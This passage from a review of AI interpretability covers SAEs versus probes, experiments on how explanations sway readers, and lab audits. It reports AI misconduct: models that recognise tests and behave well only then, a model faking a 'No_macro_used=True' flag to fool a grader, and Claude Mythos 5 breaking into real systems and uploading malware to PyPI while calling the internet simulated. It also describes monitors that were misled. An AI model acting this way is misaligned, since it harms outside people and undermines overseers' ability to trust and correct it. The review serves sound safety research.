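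Some details of the set-up favoured NLAs. The researchers applied them at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for errors in reward models. At a later layer, the NLAs' output included particular habits but not their common cause, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought such evidence had received too little.

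It is also unclear where the information in the NLA's explanation came from. Its verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the invented errors. It may have decoded the objective from the activation, or it may have detected only a sign of chocolate and filled in the rest from its own training. Either could give an auditor useful leads, but the second would be no evidence of what the model was computing in that recipe. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku would help distinguish the two.

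### SAEs against probes and prompts

A method that finds the right answer is of limited use if a simpler one finds it faster. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well SAEs and linear probes detect harmful requests. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals), and tested them on about 3,850 prompts from different sources with new jailbreaks. The data also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

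The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit even its training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activation, so the SAE had evidently lost some of the relevant information.

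The result might be specific to harmful requests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) therefore used 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to identifying basketball players. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods improved performance. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. Reporting the best test score would have favoured SAEs, because trying many versions of an SAE probe makes it more likely that one does well by luck.

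With plenty of training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, but found no average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance in language, SAE probes often did worse than simple logistic regression.

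Simple methods also have an advantage in steering, which means changing a model's behaviour rather than detecting something in it. Smith and colleagues cite other groups' negative results for SAEs on steering, including those of the 2025 benchmark AxBench, and on making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The obvious alternative for steering is to prompt the model for the desired behaviour, which requires no access to activations.

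### The case for discovery

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test the wrong task. A bank can train a probe to detect an applicant's sex, but it can't train one to detect a ground for rejection that nobody has thought of. A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* concedes that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only to discover unknown features, but still finds the results disappointing for practical uses.

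Another objection in the same comment is that Kantamneni and colleagues used one layer for every task, when the model may represent a concept in a few features at some other layer. This is a fair criticism, because they chose the layer at which the standard methods did best. But the choice of layer would not explain why SAE reconstructions lose information that a linear probe can use at the same layer.

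Some evidence suggests that SAEs help with discovery. Smith and colleagues used them to find accidental differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. They removed these differences before the main comparison, which may have helped the linear probes by stopping them from relying on the brackets. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in their own datasets with simpler methods, and Smith and colleagues think they could have found theirs without SAEs, given more time.

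The hidden-objective game is a stricter test because the auditors do not know what they are looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in an earlier automated version, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on data that included the artificial documents, but failed with one trained on other text. In their own version, SAEs had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for errors in reward models. An SAE can therefore reveal a concept the auditor never thought of if that concept was common enough in the SAE's training data. The success of NLAs supports the defenders' argument more than it supports SAEs, since it shows that a tool can be useful for discovery when probes are not an option.

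### Planted and natural faults

A planted objective may be unusually easy to find. The artificial documents described an invented study from the University of Oxford, so the model had learned a name for its fault, and some NLA explanations mentioned the study. A fault that arises in ordinary training may have no name and may not come from a small set of documents. If the loan model learned from thousands of past decisions to reject women, no single document would explain why.

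A planted objective may also be unusually hard to find. The trained model readily disclosed its objective until the researchers trained it not to. Nobody would have trained the loan model to hide its use of sex, and a few pairs of applications that differ only in sex might be enough to reveal it. A success rate from the game may therefore be higher or lower than the rate for natural faults, and cannot be used to estimate it.

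The game also doesn't measure false alarms. Every model in it had a hidden objective, so an auditor who always suspected one would always be right. A better game would include models without hidden objectives and count how often auditors wrongly suspected one.

Researchers can test a method without planting a known answer if they know how a change should affect the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this approach to check whether NLAs can detect that a model suspects it is being tested. They compared tests with real conversations, pushed the model's activations towards or away from such suspicion, and rewrote test prompts to sound more natural. The NLA measure moved in the expected direction each time, though some of the changes after rewriting were small enough to be noise. This supports using the measure to compare two tests, but not to estimate how often a model is suspicious.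 On one test the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it was being tested, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

Natural faults can provide a known answer once someone finds the cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA explanations suggested that the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. They then found such examples in the data. This is a success on a fault that nobody planted, but calculating a success rate would also require counting the NLA leads that turned out to be wrong.

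## Experiments on how explanations affect the people who read them

Many explanations go to people who have only minutes to decide, such as a loan officer looking at a model's recommendation. To study how explanations affect them, researchers give several groups the same cases and model outputs, change only the explanation, and compare the groups' decisions.

### Noticing a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its mistakes, in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple formula that adds a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom. Some saw the formula and others saw only the price it predicted. The formula used either two features or eight.

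In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. On ordinary apartments, people would on average have done better by copying the model.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

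In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself, so they showed half of the 800 participants in the fourth experiment a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which the formula alone does not reveal. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. With the warning, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

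### Accepting advice whether or not it is right

Many early studies found that people make better decisions with an AI that explains its answers than they do alone. In most of them, however, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) cites an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87%.

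Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument. Each group had about 100 people after screening.

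People judged 82% of the beer reviews correctly on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it most. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them. They mostly made people agree with the AI more. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong.

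A little algebra shows why the same behaviour can look like a benefit in one study and useless in another. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases. If people accept right advice at rate $r$ and reject wrong advice at rate $w$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)\,w$$

If an explanation makes people accept all advice more often, by $d$, then $r$ rises by $d$ and $w$ falls by $d$, so accuracy changes by $(2a-1)d$. For example, 10 extra percentage points of acceptance add 5 points of accuracy if the AI is right 75% of the time, and none if it is right half the time. Higher accuracy therefore does not by itself show that people have become better at spotting bad advice.

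Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured separately how often people accepted right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. Their 240 participants each judged whether 16 used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 on cases chosen so that it was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised participants' accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Acceptance of right advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could be due to chance. The gain therefore came from participants agreeing with the AI more often. Every group scored between 62% and 67%, so all of them would have done better by always following the AI's advice.

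Some participants also saw two separate verdicts from the AI, one based on the photos and one on the technical data. The researchers made sure the final advice was right equally often whether or not these verdicts agreed. People still accepted the advice more often when they saw agreement, and seeing a conflict did not change their decisions.

Larger reviews have found similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite one meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further. In another, covering 106 experiments, people working with an AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

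### Data scientists and their own tools

Most of these participants were laypeople, and professionals might read explanations more critically. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalised additive model (GAM), which people can read directly because it adds up one curve per feature.

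The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the charts. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned it. One was "Not sure why" age 38 mattered so much, but decided the result made sense because the chart showed it. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Since nobody worked without a tool, the study cannot show whether the tools helped or hindered participants.

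In a randomised test within a survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions about it, nor significantly less likely to consider it ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model's readiness above the neutral point.

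More experienced data scientists were less often misled by the false charts. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were false.

### Persuasive explanations from language models

People need no training to read a written explanation, and a language model can write one for a false claim as easily as for a true one. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Some saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

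A wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason for the verdict raised it by another 0.32. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. Reasons that did not logically support the verdict were less convincing by 0.35 points, so readers paid some attention to the argument, but checking the logic does not protect them from a valid argument with a false premise.

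The claim in the paper's title is less well supported. Danry and colleagues did not plan the comparison with honest explanations beforehand. It also measures how much people changed their ratings, and someone who already doubts a false headline can't change their rating much when an honest AI agrees.

Recent reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether these traces help people who cannot easily check the answer. They showed 125 high school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong.

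| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against an answer improved people's judgement of both right and wrong answers. Their figures do not quite support this, because the summary also improved both. Each group had only 25 people and about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance. Showing both arguments may still help, since an argument against the answer gives people a reason to reject it. Bansal and colleagues had tried a similar approach, also explaining the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less in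 those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

People can miss faults in an explanation even when asked to look for them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI-written chain of reasoning about a moral question and asked whether it contained an error. Participants reported an error in 69% of the chains with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the chains with no planted error. Missing steps were the most common fault in models' unaltered reasoning. A bank's letter that leaves out the influence of the applicant's sex has this kind of fault.

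Confident wording made errors harder to notice. Words such as "definitely" cut the odds of reporting an error by about 40%, which would lower a detection rate of 60% to about 48%. People's stated trust in the system did not change, so a company that only asked its users about trust would miss the effect.

### When explanations helped

Explanations helped more when people could check something in them. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to verify a claim predicted their reliance better than the presence of an explanation did. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Visible inconsistencies in an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers.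 The loan officer can easily check "the payslip on page 2 shows €1,400 a month", but not a score of 0.45 for income.

New information about the case, such as the warning about the unusual apartment, also helped. People who already know the answer have less to gain from an explanation. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who thought they might be able to solve a problem judged 64% of answers correctly with arguments for and against, and 47% with no explanation. Those who said they knew the solution did better with no explanation (80%) than with arguments for and against (62%), though this subgroup was small.

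It is easier to make people more cautious than to help them judge which answers to rely on. The same review describes a test of three measures with 400 people: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some settings, but they generally did not improve how well people's reliance matched the correctness of the answers. Some participants became more confident after making a poor choice.

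### Paid tasks and real decisions

Most of these experiments took less than an hour, and no one's loan or job depended on the result, though Bansal and colleagues did pay bonuses for accuracy. A loan officer who handles similar cases for years could learn when the model fails, or could stop reading the explanations. Sessions in Bansal and colleagues' study of reviews averaged 13 minutes, which is too short for either effect to appear. The models ranged from a linear formula to GPT-5.1, and the older results may underestimate how persuasive current models can be.

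None of these experiments tested explanations drawn from a language model's activations, such as SAE features, circuits or NLA texts. In their image-model study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could predict what activates a unit, but did not ask them to use that knowledge to make a decision. So it is unknown whether an NLA's description of the loan model would help an officer catch a bad decision or would only make the recommendation more convincing.

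### How user testing can favour explanations that hide unfairness

Companies can run similar experiments and keep the explanation that users respond to best. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021) shows how this can hide discrimination even if nobody intends it.

He asked 800 people to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. The details came from the record of a real woman whose application his model refused but would have accepted from a man. In half of the scenarios the model used the applicant's sex, and in the other half it did not. About 100 people saw each version, with no explanation or one of three kinds:

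- a points system, which listed the points for every answer, including 39 for men and 37 for women;
- a chart of Shapley values, with a bar for each feature;
- a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to approval. It covered only the amount and length of the loan, because an applicant can change these.

John-Mathews then counted how many people wrote a critical comment about the decision:

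| Explanation | Model used sex | Model did not use sex |
|---|---|---|
| Points system | 51% | 35% |
| Shapley values | 55% | 44% |
| Counterfactual | 38% | 39% |

The counterfactual text was identical in both versions and never mentioned sex, so readers could not learn of the discrimination from it. With the points system, significantly more people criticised the decision when the model used sex. The increase was not significant with the Shapley chart, but people who saw the chart rated the discriminatory decision as significantly less fair and trusted it less.

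Suppose the bank tests all three explanations and keeps the one that draws the least criticism. If its model ignores sex, the points system draws the least, at 35%, though its small lead over the counterfactual could be due to chance. If the model discriminates, criticism of the two more revealing explanations rises, and the counterfactual draws the least, at 38%. The bank is therefore most likely to reject an explanation that can expose discrimination when its model discriminates. This can happen without the staff knowing that the model is unfair, because they see only that one letter leads to fewer complaints, whereas fairwashing is deliberate deception.

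The most effective letter gave unreasonable advice. It said that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had asked for €3,000 to €4,000 instead of €1,500. People who read it still criticised the discriminatory decision less often than those who received no explanation, 55% of whom wrote a critical comment.

In this experiment, the SHAP chart did more than the counterfactual to help people object to an unfair decision. This complicates the common recommendation to use counterfactuals. Martens and colleagues, for example, suggest that a counterfactual can be more useful than a long list of features, and give a SHAP chart sent to a lay applicant as an example of an incoherent explanation. A counterfactual is probably more useful to someone who wants to know what to change.

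Ratings of helpfulness could have a similar effect on explanations by language models. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people found one-sided arguments for an answer helpful in 83% of cases, more than any other kind of explanation. They also accepted the most wrong answers when they read this kind. A company that selected explanations by such ratings would have chosen the one-sided arguments.

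John-Mathews's numbers are less reliable than the mechanism. He counted all critical comments, including those that had nothing to do with sex. The points system also contained an error, at least as printed in the paper's appendix: the applicant's points in the discriminatory version add up to 243, above the pass mark of 210, but the refusal letter gave a total of 201. Some participants may have been objecting to the arithmetic. The mechanism requires only that more revealing explanations attract more criticism of an unfair decision and that the company keeps whichever explanation attracts the least criticism.

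One remedy would be to test explanations on a deliberately unfair decision and keep those that help people notice the unfairness, but the result would depend on who took part. Among people with higher education, criticism rose from 46% to 62% when the model used sex. Among others it rose from 31% to 40%, which was not statistically significant. A company would therefore have to test each explanation on many groups. John-Mathews proposes instead that experts or auditors examine the algorithm without relying on users' reactions.

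## How interpretability is used in companies and frontier laboratories

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. They found that most explanations in use went to machine learning engineers for debugging, not to the people affected by the models' decisions. Engineers can follow up an explanation with further tests, but someone whose application a model rejected cannot, so an explanation's success in debugging is little evidence that it would help that person.

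Engineers often use several interpretability methods, which can give conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists and found that they resolved such conflicts with rules of thumb, for example by choosing the explanation that best matched their intuition. This undermines debugging, because an explanation that reveals something unexpected in the model is unlikely to match an engineer's intuition. It is better to ask what each method measures, or to change the input and run the model again.

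Some organisations avoid opaque models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses because nobody can fully set limits on a model's behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful. Frontier developers build such models anyway and use interpretability mainly to find out whether a model is safe to release and why it misbehaved.

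### Steering a model that recognises tests

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it lies, sabotages work or misbehaves in other ways. The results are misleading if the model recognises the tests and behaves well only during them. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes how Anthropic ran into the problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by steering the model. They took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model worked:

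$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad h \rightarrow h - \alpha v$$

Here $h_{\text{test}}$ comes from a prompt that suggests a test, $h_{\text{ordinary}}$ from one that does not, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With this vector subtracted, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

Anthropic could not have learned this from the original scores. But the tests are designed to tempt the model, so 8% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. Steering can also have side effects that raise the rate, for example if the vector makes the model more careless in general. Google DeepMind's researchers consider it a core difficulty of such work to verify that a change in behaviour comes from reduced evaluation awareness.

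### Suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 did not write down

Developers usually detect evaluation awareness by reading what a model writes, which misses any suspicion of being tested that the model does not write down. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for such suspicion. In one test, the model learned that an engineer named Kyle was about to replace it and was having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

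To measure how common this was, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each. A grading model checked whether each explanation referred to a test, and counted the transcript as aware if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote down a suspicion. Written suspicion exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test.

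The 5% threshold is close to the rate in ordinary use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions (4%) by Anthropic's own staff, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% may not differ from the rate in ordinary use.

The percentage also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If the grading model wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, and these errors were independent, sampling 50 tokens would produce a false alarm in about 5% of transcripts, and sampling 500 would produce one in about 39%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary.

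The researchers tested the measure by making three changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion, then checking whether the measure rose or fell accordingly. They had no correct answers to check it against, because nobody can observe what a model believes.

- **Tests and real use.** The measure was generally higher on evaluations than in real conversations. The researchers also included real conversations flagged for harmful requests, which superficially resemble safety tests.
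- **Steering.** They added or subtracted a vector for being tested, at about a tenth of the typical size of an activation. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it.
- **Realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

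The steering result is less informative than it looks because the researchers put a vector for "test" into the activations that the NLA then read, so it may have detected only what they had inserted. Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem, but it also removes the exam-question format, which an NLA could mention even if the model drew no conclusion from it. The researchers found it difficult to design a grader that distinguished mentions of the format from signs that the model had drawn a conclusion from it.

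A simpler approach would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because a model that rereads the whole conversation may work out the answer only when asked, and because a deceptive model may lie. They acknowledge that a linear probe could also avoid both problems.

### Diagnosing faults before release

Auditors also use NLAs to choose between explanations of a known fault. In another pre-release check, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, even though its instructions required it to report results accurately.

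This could have been deliberate concealment or a failure to use the tool's result. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the model attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The evidence against a plan to deceive is weaker, because it rests on finding no earlier references to deception, and the explanations leave out part of every activation.

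The audit of Claude Mythos Preview used NLAs to examine a case in which the model broke an instruction not to use macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. The model used a macro and added a line that set "No_macro_used=True". The NLA explanations described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader. The false line is suspicious in itself, so the NLAs mainly added a possible motive.

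These examples show that NLAs can give auditors useful leads, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for publication.

### Investigating real break-ins

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack a fictional target in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic first said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. The company later withdrew that claim because the only evidence for it was what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

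In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install their tools. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model generally described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

Anthropic examined this run in several ways:

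| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the model's reasoning as evidence came in | The model clearly recognised signs of the real internet at about 1% of its actions |
| Show each piece of evidence separately to another copy of the model | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems |
| Add evidence that the target was real, just before the decision to upload | The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often |
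| Add a line stating that the target was on the public internet | The model never continued with the original upload |
| Apply NLAs to 234 actions that the model described as simulated | 44 carried a signal that the environment was real |
| Look for activations associated with words of doubt, such as "perhaps" | They appeared at 11.6% of positions where the model called the environment simulated, and 8.2% in a comparison set |

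The last result comes from the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

The experiments that changed or isolated the evidence show that Mythos 5 could recognise real systems and that moderately strong evidence did not stop it. These experiments are more convincing than those that read activations. Anthropic calls the interpretability results only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not reflect its internal state. The NLA figure of 44 in 234 would be easier to interpret alongside the rate in a run that was actually simulated. For example, one explanation mentioned a "real" Stripe payment page, but an NLA might write that about any page that looked like Stripe's.

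Anthropic also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which the model said that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. For 103 of these answers (4%), several explanations of the same answer described the model as rationalising. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text.

Another incident involved an unreleased research model. When asked what it would do if it knew its target was real, the model indicated in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed, but it continued with the task in 210 of those 225. NLAs gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The strength of this comparison depends on how many such answers there were. If there were only 15, the same rate would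 produce no signs about half the time.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Better interpretability tools alone would not have filled that gap, because they can read activations only from situations that someone has thought to run. Anthropic also did not find a single cause of the biased reasoning in its training data.

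### Why two laboratories changed course

For years, mechanistic interpretability mainly aimed to reverse-engineer a whole network by breaking it into understandable parts and explaining how those parts produce its behaviour. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given this up as its main goal. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. Most existing methods struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, which appears in large models that reason at length, use tools and act over many turns. SAE reconstructions still had large errors, and backup components like those in GPT-2 small made it hard to interpret the effect of disabling a component.

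The team's experience with SAEs influenced the decision. Its researchers spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error, but could not tell how useful a given reduction was. They learned far more from practical tests, such as the comparison with linear probes on harmful requests. They now choose a measurable task that stands in for a safety problem (a "proxy task") and first try simple methods such as prompting and probes. They develop new methods only when those fail.

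Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that there are more incidents to investigate, and the central question is often what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

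Another reason is that developers may soon learn less from models' written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings come from the developers' own tests, and Anthropic's finding is about what the model can do, which may differ from what it usually does.

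Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor when there is plenty of it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's argument led them to treat the environment as simulated. This is a good reason to develop monitors that read activations, but other safeguards may be enough in some cases. The cybersecurity filters that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

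OpenAI's talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership suggest that it sees value in research on neurons, but they are not evidence that the research has made any model safer.

### The case for full understanding

Google DeepMind's researchers describe reverse-engineering as one bet among several and want to judge it by its practical results. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that this standard discourages the curiosity behind major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, let alone uses within ten years. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

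*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers do have an advantage over biologists, because they can rerun a model with a single number changed, which no biologist can do with a cell. But people designed only the training process, not the mechanisms it produced, so having built the network helps less than the comparison suggests.

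*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the new approach selects the wrong work, because a method can beat simpler ones on a practical task without producing any understanding. It argues that NLAs fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a statement, and the verbalizer can invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for. This is a fair criticism of NLAs as explanations, but it underrates their practical value, since they helped agents find a hidden objective without the training data.

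The choice between the two programmes depends largely on how much weight to give unanticipated failures. Google DeepMind's researchers give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. Developers would discover the fault only if they had another way to find the lies. A complete account of the model would not depend on choosing the right benchmark, but no one is close to having such an account for a frontier model.

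Work on nearer-term goals has been more successful so far, as the Sonnet 4.5 case shows. That is a reason to give it most of the effort, but not a reason to stop working on full reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind listed superposition among the obstacles to full reverse-engineering, and the neuron experiments of late 2026 suggest it may be a smaller obstacle than most researchers had assumed.

### What outsiders can check

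Most of the evidence about frontier models comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 break-in, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of the model's written reasoning. Checking the NLA results would require the model's activations, which the transcript does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and NLAs for several open models, so outsiders can test the method but not the findings about Claude.

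Outside reviewers have often worked with limited access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator. The review relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the break-ins, Anthropic has since granted METR much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the incident period and to staff who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks.

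Governments can also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for its *Investigating models for misalignment*. UK AISI later ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across several models, and agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

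The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so its researchers faced the same question as Anthropic about what the agents believed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August they were not yet sure when an agent had understood that its actions were real. By October, both organisations had found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. Researchers with access to the activations could investigate this by steering the newer models away from evaluation awareness, as Lindsey's team did with Sonnet 4.5, and checking whether the attacks return.

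## Ethical arguments about what explanations owe and to whom

Anthropic decided how much to disclose about the Mythos 5 break-in, just as a bank decides what to tell a rejected applicant. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a company owes anyone an explanation and what a decent one must contain. Experiments cannot settle either question, though they can test whether an explanation is accurate and what readers do with it.

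### Explanation as a duty between people

*Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023) starts from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's idea that a moral duty has to bind both sides. A business owner who asks a banker to judge her loan application on its merits must accept that he could demand the same of her if their roles were reversed.

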